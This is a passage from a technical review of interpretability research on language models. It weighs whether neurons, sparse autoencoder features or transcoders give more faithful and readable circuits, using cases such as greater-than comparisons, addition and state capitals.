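Some of these features resemble the earlier neurons, but as a group they look less like a comparison. The large-number feature promotes 62 even when the start year is 90. The parity feature ranked sixth of 146 in its effect on the answer 20, although whether a year is even doesn't determine whether it is later than another. In ordinary text, the parity feature is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". Goodfire's researchers interpret it as a general representation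 of opposites that the model also applies to odd and even numbers.

The use of a single prompt probably explains much of the narrowness. A feature that matters only after 1711 had a good chance of being selected, but one that matters only after 1747 could not be. Hanna, Liu and Variengien selected their neurons by combining results from many prompts. Goodfire's researchers suggest that doing the same with CLT features might remove distracting ones and leave a circuit closer to the original. Using a single prompt would explain the single-year feature better than the parity feature, which has an effect after every odd start year and so would turn up in about half of the prompts.

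The component circuit also has better causal support for now, even though Shi and colleagues found that about half of its links were unnecessary. Goodfire's analysis measures only a feature's direct effect on the logits and reports no interventions. Its results sometimes conflict with the text that activates a feature. The large-number feature is most active before the larger dates in a passage, which suggests that its activation depends on the other dates, but its measured effect hardly changes with the start year. Goodfire's researchers could not explain this, but they note that the measure was designed for ordinary transformers and treats each feature in isolation. A useful test would be to suppress the parity feature's output in GPT-2 and see whether odd end years become more likely after odd start years.

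### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues searched the MLP activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the two steps in Gemma-2 2B's Dallas graph, first Texas and then "Austin". They wrote 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". For each question, they multiplied every activation by the gradient of the five highest logits. They computed this gradient with the model's attention weights, normalisation and MLP gates held fixed.

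For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total. Arora and colleagues had already excluded 12 neurons that were active on every dataset and at many positions. They picked 23 of the 257 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six categories: "Dallas", "state", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The same categories appear in Anthropic's earlier graph of Haiku.

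Steering a group here means multiplying its activations by a chosen factor while the original model runs. Steering changed the model's first choice for every group except "state". When the "Texas" group was suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. This is what we would expect if the model first works out the state and then looks up its capital.

Arora and colleagues also varied the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group between zero and twice its normal value. For most questions in the dataset, this was enough to change the model's first choice from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that the state is available inside the model as an intermediate step.

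The agreement is notable because the models, prompts and units all differ, but two things weaken it. First, the researchers knew the six categories before they chose 23 neurons from 257, and they selected a steering factor between −4 and 4 for each group. *ADAG* partly addresses this concern, because the same team's software formed its "Dallas Texas" group without being given the categories. Second, both methods fix the attention weights and add up linear effects. Their ways of tracing connections are therefore much less independent than their choices of units, and an error from fixing attention could affect both.

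The two methods also largely agreed on another task, giving the opposite of a word in several languages. Arora and colleagues tested 54 prompts in nine languages and found neurons for the language of the prompt, the concept (such as "hot") and the attribute (such as temperature). Anthropic's graphs had features of all three types. However, no single neuron represented the relation "opposite of" on every prompt.

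### One prompt and many

Lindsey and colleagues call a graph built from one prompt an execution trace rather than a general algorithm. Researchers found the helix by comparing the model's activations on hundreds of numbers, and they could not have found it from a single prompt.

A trace and a general rule can therefore both be correct. If a model had a separate unit for each of the 100 pairs of last digits, a graph for 57 + 39 would show only the unit for 7 and 9, which promotes answers ending in 6. Someone who saw only that graph would call the mechanism a lookup, even though the 100 units together implement addition with the tens dropped. Likewise, in the greater-than task, features that each handle a few start years could together implement a general comparison.

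The graph could look the same even if the model used a circle and no table, because transcoders can shatter a geometric structure. The effect is easy to reproduce on paper. Place the ten digits at equal distances around a circle, 36 degrees apart, and compare two dictionaries that both rebuild every point exactly:

- One has four features, for right, left, up and down. The digits 0 and 5 lie on an axis and need one active feature each, and the other eight digits need two. On average, 1.8 features are active, with a total strength of 1.26.
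- The other has ten features, one for each digit. Every digit needs a single active feature of strength 1.

A penalty on active features favours the dictionary with ten features, as long as there is room for them. The circle then appears in a graph as ten separate nodes, with nothing to show that 3 lies next to 4. The output directions of neighbouring digit features are still 36 degrees apart, so a researcher could recover the circle by comparing all ten. Lindsey and colleagues propose merging the graphs of many prompts, or training new replacement models that preserve the relationships between inputs, as remedies.

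The lookup tables need not be artifacts of the transcoders, because the neurons that Arora and colleagues found for each last digit belong to the model itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix in Llama3.1-8B, the base model for the Instruct version, so this model seems to have both a circular code for numbers and neurons that respond to single digits. The neuron in the earlier example shows how the two could be connected, since it reads a circle but is active only for sums ending in 2.

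This may also be why the methods agree more on capitals. Texas and Austin are separate items with no natural order, so a dictionary that gives each its own feature leaves little out. Most of the disagreement on addition and greater-than concerns how the model represents or uses the order of numbers and years.

### Three explanations of the differences

One explanation is that researchers use the methods to answer different questions. Lindsey and colleagues take this view when they distinguish traces from algorithms, and Goodfire's researchers take a similar view when they expect features chosen over many prompts to look more like the original circuit. If they are right, the accounts should agree more when researchers use the same model and prompts and combine many graphs. This explanation fits the narrow features in the greater-than task and much of the evidence on addition well, but it cannot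 reconcile the claim that models use no robust algorithm for addition with the claim that they use a specific one.

**At least one answer is an artefact of its method.** Lindsey and colleagues hold this view too, since they warn that transcoders may misrepresent the overall structure of a model's representations. Arora and colleagues go further, arguing that learned dictionaries only approximate the model and may rest on unjustified assumptions about the geometry and frequency of features, so researchers should get as far as they can with neurons first. Of the findings above, the parity feature is the most likely artefact, because it doesn't help with the task and nobody has reported an intervention on it. Analyses without dictionaries can have artefacts too. Nikankin and colleagues chose their rule types after looking at the neurons, and an overlap of just over 60% leaves many prompts on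 which a neuron does not follow its rule.

One view is that several answers are equally valid. Makou and colleagues hold this view about circuits, expecting that one task can have several that work. Kantamneni and Tegmark make the more modest suggestion that a model may combine several algorithms, in which case each account would describe only part of the model. The stronger claim is that two complete accounts can fit equally well. A table of all 100 pairs of last digits and a rotation around a circle give the same output for every pair, so no test on ordinary sums could tell them apart, but an intervention might. If a researcher set the model's internal value halfway between 7 and 8, a rotation should move the answer by half a step, whereas a table has no entry for that value. However, neurons that respond gradually could make the two harder to distinguish, because two neighbouring entries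 would then both be partly active.

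## Whether learned features make better units than neurons

Earlier evidence favoured features, although Arora and colleagues want researchers to exhaust what neurons can explain before training dictionaries. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied subject-verb agreement, where a model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". They searched the six-layer model Pythia-70M for circuits of SAE features and circuits of neurons. Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes kept most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to keep half of it. Ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit removed the model's ability to do the task, while getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds of them.

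The comparison gave features two advantages. Some nodes in the feature circuits were error nodes, each of which is a vector of 512 numbers in this model. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing such a node with one neuron is unfair, so they repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP layers did limited damage, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score that any circuit could reach.

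The other advantage comes from Marks and colleagues' loose use of the word "neuron". Their neurons were coordinates of the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, not MLP activations.

### A stronger baseline

Suppose one MLP activation is high whenever the subject is plural. It adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, and that direction usually has nonzero components in nearly all 512 coordinates. A circuit of MLP activations can include this signal with one node, but a circuit of output coordinates may need hundreds. An SAE trained on the MLP output can learn the direction as a feature, and a circuit of SAE features then also needs only one node. Comparing SAE features with output coordinates therefore shows that directions are better units than arbitrary coordinates, which neither side disputes, but it leaves open whether MLP activations would work as well as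 SAE features.

Arora and colleagues added MLP activations to the comparison. They built on the earlier study's code and used the same four sentence patterns, this time with the Llama 3.1 8B base model. For each pattern, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of prompts that differ in the number of a noun, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. They kept the k highest-ranked units, set all other units of the same type to their mean, and measured faithfulness and circuit completeness for different values of k. The SAEs came from the public collection Llama Scope and had eight times as many features as input dimensions. The SAEs' error terms could also be nodes in the circuit.

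The first ranking used integrated gradients, averaged over ten points. It gave MLP activations the hundredfold advantage over MLP output coordinates mentioned earlier, but circuits of MLP activations were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Relevance patching (RelP), a different ranking method, closed the gap. With it, about 200 MLP activations gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

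Arora and colleagues also found that MLP activations had more extreme importance scores than the other coordinates, so the top few accounted for more of the total. Among MLP output coordinates, the high scores were concentrated in the last two layers.

The finding held when the ranking used only the original prompts, without counterfactuals. In Gemma-2 2B and 9B, MLP activations again came close to SAE features, and quadrupling the size of the smaller model's dictionaries made little difference. The MIB benchmark also found no advantage for SAE features on a related test. The neuron circuit for state capitals shows that the approach extends beyond grammar.

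These 200 neurons are not comparable to the 100 features of Marks and colleagues, who ablated attention, MLP and residual stream nodes together. Each test here ablated only one type of unit, so the attention heads ran as usual while most of the MLP activations were fixed at their means. The fair comparison is between features and neurons within one model.

### How RelP ranks units

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, describe the method, which Arora and colleagues developed at the same time. It keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the ordinary gradient with a different coefficient, ρ:

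score(v) = (v′ − v) · ρ(v)

Here v and v′ are the unit's values on the original and the counterfactual prompt. RelP computes ρ by taking the gradient through a simplified model that has the same activations on the original prompt but treats parts of its nonlinear operations as constants. The rules for this simplification come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes a network's output score back through the layers and divides it among their inputs.

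| Operation | RelP's rule |
|---|---|
| Normalisation, which divides the stream by a number that depends on it | Hold the divisor fixed |
| An activation function such as SiLU, x · σ(x) | Hold σ(x) fixed |
| Attention, a weighted sum over positions | Hold the attention weights fixed |
| A product of two signals, as in a gated MLP | Halve the gradient |
| A linear layer | Use the ordinary gradient, in the simplest version |

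The ordinary gradient can be misleading, as it is for SiLU. This function reaches its lowest value, −0.28, at an input of −1.28, where its slope is zero. The gradient therefore assigns that input no influence, although changing the input to zero would raise the output by 0.28. RelP holds σ(−1.28) = 0.22 fixed and correctly estimates the change as 1.28 × 0.22 = 0.28.

The halving rule prevents double counting. In a gated MLP, an activation h = SiLU(g) · u depends on the layer's input through both g and u. For a single input x = 1 with g = 2x and u = 3x, h is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28, because SiLU(g) = g · σ(g) and σ(2) = 0.88. If σ(g) is held fixed at 0.88, h is proportional to x², so the gradient times the input is 10.56, which the rule halves to recover 5.28.

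Both estimates are exact because the comparison value is zero. If the input to SiLU changes from −1.28 to 2 instead, the output rises by 2.04, but the estimate is only 3.28 × 0.22 = 0.72. RelP's accuracy on real counterfactual prompts therefore has to be tested by experiment. On 100 IOI prompt pairs in GPT-2 Large, its scores for MLP outputs correlated at 0.956 with the true effects of patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement for attention outputs was smaller. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needed ten in these experiments.

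Arora and colleagues used RelP only to choose the neurons, then tested the circuits on the original model. A bad RelP estimate could therefore make a circuit worse, but it could not inflate the circuit's score.

RelP alone does not explain why the conclusion changed, because the gap remained when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied it to Pythia-70M with the SAEs from the original study. About 100 features explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons explained half. The switch from output coordinates to MLP activations probably mattered more. But the change of model may also account for part of the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B is about a hundred times larger than Pythia-70M and has gated MLPs. Repeating the test on Pythia-70M with MLP activations would separate the effect of the switch from that of the model.

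### Transcoders, SAEs and the neurons inside them

Researchers who prefer features also disagree about which dictionary to use. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, found transcoders at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and readability, on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's report on Gemma Scope, a large set of dictionaries released the same year, found SAEs more faithful. At equal sparsity, replacing the MLP's output with a transcoder's raised the prediction loss of Gemma 2 2B more than replacing it with an SAE's reconstruction did.

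The Gemma Scope team suggested several reasons. Transcoders may scale less well or work poorly with gated MLPs, newer training methods such as JumpReLU may help SAEs more, or one of the two teams may have made a coding error. An SAE also has an easier task because it reconstructs its own input. A somewhat higher loss may be acceptable for a dictionary that describes both the computation and its result. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) cites later work by Paulo and colleagues in which transcoders scored above SAEs on readability.

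Shabalin and Piotrowski compare transcoders with neurons. They count each neuron in a gated MLP as two units, because its activation can be positive or negative and the two signs often go with different inputs. At each token, they keep only the most active units, typically around 50, and set the rest to zero. These pruned neurons did badly when used directly as a replacement for Gemma 3 4B's MLP layers. But after they trained one linear map to correct the pruned output, the replacement model's predictions were closer to the original's than a transcoder's were, measured by KL divergence.

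The pruned neurons still reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately than the transcoders did. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without mattering for the model's behaviour. But their comparison favours neurons, because they trained the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence, which the usual transcoder objective does not include.

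They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up a small part of most dictionaries but roughly half of all feature activity in late layers. In the late layers of Gemma 3, their share of activity rose from 58% in the 1B model to 83% in the 27B model. In all but one of the transcoders, neuron features also made up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers. They were much rarer in early layers.

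Two methods that seem to use different units may therefore often describe the same ones. This could partly explain why neurons and transcoder features gave such similar steps for state capitals. This overlap also matters for addition, which earlier work had traced to 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1 8B. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neuron features for these neurons in a transcoder, and ablating what the features contribute lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

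To see which features capture the MLP's own computation, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a small change in a layer's input changes its output. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone did just as well, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. The comparison favours neurons to some extent, since a feature that copies a neuron's weights will respond to small changes in a similar way. It also gives little information about large interventions, which Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test for the full dictionary.

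### Whether features are canonical

The case for learned features is strongest if a dictionary finds the list of concepts that the model itself uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its features do not break down into smaller ones. They tested completeness by SAE stitching, which inserts features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of the inserted features could replace similar ones already there. Others improved the reconstruction of the model's activations when added, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

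Leask and colleagues tested whether features can be broken down further by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the first one's feature directions instead of on activations. Many features were combinations of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A small dictionary can therefore miss features, while a large one can contain combinations of simpler features. Leask and colleagues suggest looking for other ways to find canonical units, or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

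Retraining tests whether a dictionary's features are unique. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in the random seed and counted the features that appeared in both. About 9,800 features did when each dictionary had 32,000, and only about 22,000 did when each had a million. The second count is close to the layer's number of neurons, which is 20,480 when each is counted twice, even though the dictionary was almost 50 times that size. About half of the stable features in the largest dictionary were neuron features.

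They then set the features' reading directions close to those of neurons at the start of training. This raised the share of features whose reading direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron's from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Two dictionaries can thus do equally well on the training objective with very different units, so anyone reading a circuit built from one of them needs another reason to prefer its units.

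Neurons meet some of Leask and colleagues' conditions. Everyone who examines the same model finds the same neurons, and together they produce the MLP's output exactly, without an error node. But many neurons are polysemantic, so they are not atomic. Showing that neuron circuits are small does not solve that problem.

### Small circuits and readable circuits

Defenders of features can reply that a small circuit may still be hard to read. Yin and colleagues assume that SAE features produce cleaner circuits that are easier for people to understand. Marks and colleagues tested this by asking people to rate how interpretable single units were, from 0 to 100.

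| Units rated | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Most important for one type of subject-verb agreement | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Most important for classifying people's professions from biographies | 81.5 | 36.0 |

The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other readers might give different scores. A bigger problem is that the ratings have the same weak baseline as the circuit sizes, because the neurons were again coordinates of hidden vectors, not MLP activations.

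Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with MLP neurons, using a language model to judge how well the texts that activate one unit can be told apart from those that activate others. Neurons did about as well as features on the strongest activations, but clearly worse when the examples covered the whole range of activation strengths. A neuron's label may therefore be accurate when the neuron is very active and wrong when it is only moderately active. Circuits that keep only the most active neurons avoid some of this problem, but they ignore weaker signals that the model may use.

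Features have a clear advantage for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and, for each one, looked for the single unit that best indicated whether a text contained it. The chosen neurons had a mean score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers looked at the text that most activated each chosen unit, the transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none, which shows that a neuron can help detect a phrase without representing that phrase specifically.

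Dictionaries can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 activate, but all three also respond to other things. The transcoder combines groups of two to four neurons into features that respond specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve some polysemanticity, though they are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

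Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to read easily. The links are an even bigger obstacle than the nodes, because reaching 80% faithfulness took tens of thousands of links among the 1,000 most important neurons. Many of the neurons do make sense, though. In a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another, in layer 30, activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Automatic labels can be vaguer than what a person sees in the examples. The label for the layer-17 neuron, for instance, begins "words indicating qualities or categories".

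Feature circuits have a similar problem. Marks and colleagues wanted one small enough to label by hand, so they raised the threshold for including a node until 86 nodes remained. The resulting circuit was easy to follow. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the clause that separates the subject from the verb, and the rest promote the matching verb form. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21. On this task, neither side has yet presented a circuit that is easy to read and also explains most of the behaviour.

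Comparing published label scores would not settle whether neurons or features are more readable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled SAE features for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B while varying the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels and their wording. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Averages were steadier than the scores of single features. Mean detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. Average scores for neurons and features can therefore be worth comparing if the same procedure produced both, but a ranking of individual units may change with a different draw of examples.

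### An experiment that could settle the question

Marks and colleagues measured size, faithfulness and readability together, but they compared features with the wrong neurons. Arora and colleagues used the better baseline but did not compare how readable the units were. A decisive experiment would use one model, one set of tasks and one attribution method to build circuits from MLP activations, SAE features and transcoder features. The circuits would all have to be equally faithful without error nodes, which nobody can label, and the same procedure would have to label all the units.

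Readers would then study a circuit for a fixed time, without knowing which type of unit it contains, and predict what happens when researchers suppress or strengthen part of it on new prompts. The researchers would run those interventions on the original model and count the correct predictions. A reader could do well only if the circuit was small enough to understand, the labels were accurate and the model used the units. Some readers should receive circuits with shuffled labels, to show how much people can guess from the task alone. Training several dictionaries from different seeds would show whether the result depends on a single training run.

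A comparison of feature and neuron circuits would need to cover more than subject-verb agreement, because neurons seem weakest in early layers and on narrow concepts such as particular phrases. If readers predicted the model's behavior better from feature circuits across varied tasks, that would justify training dictionaries. If they did equally well with neurons, a dictionary would add approximation error without making the model easier to understand. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest a mixed outcome, with features ahead in early layers and on narrow concepts, and little difference in late layers, where many of the active features are copies of neurons.

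## How much of each answer comes from the method's approximations

These methods approximate in several places besides dictionary training. Many circuit searches estimate the effect of a patch without running it. Attribution graphs hold the attention weights and the list of active features fixed, and add constants for whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct. The score of a finished circuit also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the rest of the model. If the accounts of addition and greater-than conflict because of these approximations, they should agree more when researchers replace an approximation with a better one or with the exact computation. Researchers have tried this for most of the approximations, but seldom on those two tasks.

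### Gradient estimates

Attribution patching approximates the output as changing at a constant rate as an activation moves from its original value to its counterfactual value. Suppose a unit computes max(0, v − 1), with v = 0 on the original prompt and v = 2 on the counterfactual prompt. Patching v raises the unit's output from 0 to 1, so the true effect is 1. The estimate is 2 × 0 = 0 using the gradient at v = 0, and 2 × 1 = 2 using the gradient at v = 2. Integrated gradients average the gradient between these two values. The gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so the estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the true effect.

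The estimate of zero does more harm than the estimate of 2, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring links drops this one even if the behaviour depends on it. If the researcher swaps the two prompts, the search overestimates the same link's importance by a factor of two. Two searches on the same model and prompts can therefore return different circuits depending on which prompt they start from.

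Integrated gradients still have some error when they use only a few points. If the unit starts to respond at 1.4 instead of 1, the true effect is 0.6. Of four evenly spaced points (0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75), only the last has a slope of 1, so the average slope is 0.25 and the estimate is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. More points reduce the error, but each requires another backward pass.

A single bad estimate can make a circuit unfaithful. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared circuits for subject-verb agreement found with plain gradients (EAP), integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and real activation patching. At one circuit size, the EAP circuit shared more nodes and links with the patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did. The other two circuits had good faithfulness, but the EAP circuit had poor faithfulness, probably because it lacked one link, from the model's input to its first MLP layer.

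The same paper looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made IOI circuit. That circuit had a faithfulness of zero, and the equivalent circuit for greater-than reached only 51%. A circuit can therefore contain nearly all of another's nodes and still behave very differently, so counting shared nodes is a poor way to measure whether two methods agree.

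This approximation is the easiest to remove. A researcher can rank links with integrated gradients or RelP and then run real patches on those near the cutoff. Exact scores for single links would still miss the interactions between links that Tan and colleagues describe, but they would settle some open questions, such as whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers depend on its neurons for last digits.

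### A fixed list of active features

When researchers use a graph of features to predict what an intervention will do, they usually also assume that the intervention won't change which features are active.

Suppose a TopK dictionary keeps the two highest-scoring features, and three features score 1.00, 0.40 and 0.39, so the first two are active. A researcher then zeroes a feature in the previous layer, which lowers the second score to 0.38 and leaves the others unchanged. The third feature now replaces the second, so the second's activation falls from 0.40 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 0.39. A graph with a fixed list of active features predicts only that the second will fall to 0.38.

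Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed single features in five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. Each pair covers two neighbouring layers, and each SAE has 32,768 features, of which 16 or 32 are active at a time. Zeroing one feature changed the set of active features at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When the set changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for most of the total change in feature strengths.

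Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score, active or not, and applies the TopK rule again. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, this lowered the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no change. The improvement comes mainly from choosing the features again, because most of the error remained in a control where Li tracked every feature but kept the old cutoff.

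The error from the fixed list depends on the dictionary and the size of the intervention. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, where features grow smoothly from zero, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075. With the Pythia-70M pair, it was 0.017 when Li reduced a feature by a tenth instead of removing it. Researchers who test attribution graphs make much larger changes, often to whole groups of features at once. The margin graph helps less with groups. When Li zeroed all 16 active features of the Pythia-70M pair together, the margin graph's error was slightly higher than the ordinary graph's (0.670 against 0.631). Integrated gradients with a fresh selection at the end had an error of at most 0.124 for groups of any size.

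The margin graph predicted the features better than the ordinary graph but predicted the model's output less accurately. Li inserted each graph's predicted feature strengths into Pythia-70M on a subject-verb agreement task and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the true change. The average error was 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, which was worse than the 0.237 error from predicting no change.

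In the example above, a score moved by only 0.02, so the model's activation may hardly have changed, but the dictionary's reconstruction lost 0.40 of one direction and gained 0.39 of another. If so, the reconstruction error must have shifted by nearly the opposite amount. Li's test kept the old reconstruction error, so the more accurate list of features added a jump that the model never makes.

This suggests that much of the turnover in features comes from the dictionary rather than the model. A comparison between training runs also suggests this. Li rewrote the graph from one SAE pair in terms of the features of another pair, trained from a different seed. This recovered 85% of the graph (by squared size) using all of the second pair's features, but only 47% using just the active ones. Most of the loss was on features just below the cutoff. Two graphs can therefore list different features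 even when the underlying computation is much the same.

Li's paper is a single-author preprint about graphs between SAEs at neighbouring layers, which differ in many ways from a full CLT graph. Li measured only TopK and ReLU dictionaries, while Anthropic's CLTs use JumpReLU, which also makes a feature's activation jump when it crosses its threshold. The closest evidence for CLTs is more favourable. On 20 prompts, *Circuit Tracing* compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. However, the comparison covered only features that were already active, not those that an intervention switches on.

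Anyone who only wants to know what one intervention does can rerun the model and get an exact answer. Rerunning was also faster than the margin graph in Li's timings on a graphics processor, taking 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions, compared with 10.3 for the graph.

### What error nodes hide

An error node represents the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder misses, and it has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The graph shows how that part affected later features but not what produced it, because the transcoder has no features for it. Any path traced back to an error node ends there, which is why nobody could trace Claude's refusal of the scrambled malware request.

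Larger transcoders reduce the problem, with diminishing returns. Transcoders can also be trained to make the whole replacement model behave more like the original. When Lindsey and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, the two models' outputs became more similar, but the replacement score fell slightly. The unexplained variance stayed at about 0.23, so the transcoders rebuilt the layers about as well as before.

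Matching the model's output more closely can make a graph harder to trace, as a made-up example shows. Suppose two MLP layers should add 5.0 and 3.0 to a logit, and their transcoders predict 4.4 and 3.0. Training the transcoders to match the total could raise the second prediction to 3.6. The total of 8.0 is then correct, but the graph has two errors of 0.6 in opposite directions instead of one. Because the score uses absolute values, the share of influence from features falls from 7.4 out of 8.0 (92.5%) to 8.0 out of 9.2 (87%).

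Nobody has shown that errors cancelled in this way in GPT-2. The replacement score dropped by only 0.018, and Lindsey and colleagues think a heavier weight on reconstruction, or a different training objective, might have done better. Still, the test shows that matching the original's output more closely is not enough to make the computation traceable. Skip connections also gave disappointing results on GPT-2, and the researchers suspect they pass on errors from earlier layers.

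Pruning is a deliberate choice to leave out more of the computation. For one acronym prompt in *Circuit Tracing*, a lightly pruned graph had 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a harsher one left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. Better transcoders would raise all three scores, but a graph small enough to read would still omit part of the explanation.

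### Whether cross-layer transcoders skip steps

Error nodes mark where an explanation is incomplete, but the graph doesn't show when a transcoder produces the right output through a different computation from the model's.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example in which a transcoder learns a feature that matches no unit in the original network. The network takes the absolute value of each input coordinate, and a transcoder normally learns, for each coordinate, one feature for positive values and one for negative values. Olah repeated a single input, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder then learned a feature for that input alone, because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three.

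The substitution shows up when the input changes. If the first coordinate rises from 1 to 1.3, only the first output of the real network rises, whereas the memorised feature would raise all three. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, and the memorised feature disappeared. He describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to have little confidence in it. He also expects superposition to blur a real model's Jacobian, so even a good transcoder should not match it perfectly. This makes the Jacobian similarity of about 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured in Gemma 3 4B hard to interpret, though it is low enough that the transcoder's mechanisms could easily differ from the model's.

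A CLT has more freedom to substitute one mechanism for another, because a feature that reads layer 1 can supply the output of layer 10 directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the write-up of a one-week research sprint, argues that the training objective rewards such shortcuts. (The machine learning conference ICML lists a paper of the same name for 2026.)

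In one experiment, a two-layer network with hand-set weights computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The first layer works out whether each pair differs, and a single neuron in the second layer checks whether both pairs do. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the network, which shows that it relies on the second step. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders, which cannot write to later layers, kept the two steps.

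The penalty Anthropic uses is indeed small for shortcuts. With c = 1, a feature of strength 1 that writes a vector of length 1 to one layer incurs a penalty of λ tanh(1) ≈ 0.76λ. If it writes another such vector to a second layer, the combined length is √2 and the penalty rises only to 0.89λ. Using a separate feature for the second layer would bring the total penalty to 1.52λ.

The write-up proposes adding up the lengths for each layer instead of combining them. That would raise the penalty for the shortcut to λ tanh(2) ≈ 0.96λ, still far below 1.52λ, because tanh levels off. A reader who tried this change on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers, as expected from this arithmetic. Limiting each feature to the next few layers looks more promising because it rules out the longest jumps, but the researchers had not tested it.

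Shortcuts also need more features than a faithful dictionary does, which limits their use. A faithful dictionary for the XOR network needs five features, one per neuron. A table with one feature for every input on which the network writes anything needs 12, though the trained CLT used eight by combining some. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the faithful dictionary would need 21 features and the full table over a million. Shortcuts are therefore most likely where a step has few distinct inputs, or where a passage is so common that one early feature can represent all of it.

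The evidence from real models is weaker. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma-2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's positive contributions to the top logit came from the first two layers, while those of per-layer transcoders were spread evenly across layers. Both results would be expected if CLTs skip steps, but also if they work exactly as intended, because a concept that persists through ten layers is counted only at the layer where the CLT first reads it.

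The researchers' main example is the MIT software licence, in which Gemma-2 2B continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The graph from per-layer transcoders includes features for lists of present-tense verbs. Changing the strength of these features made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has no such features, so the model appears to have memorised the sentence. The steering results suggest that Gemma uses the verb features, but one commenter replied that this CLT may just have missed a feature, and the researchers acknowledge that the per-layer transcoders could have added a step that isn't in the model.

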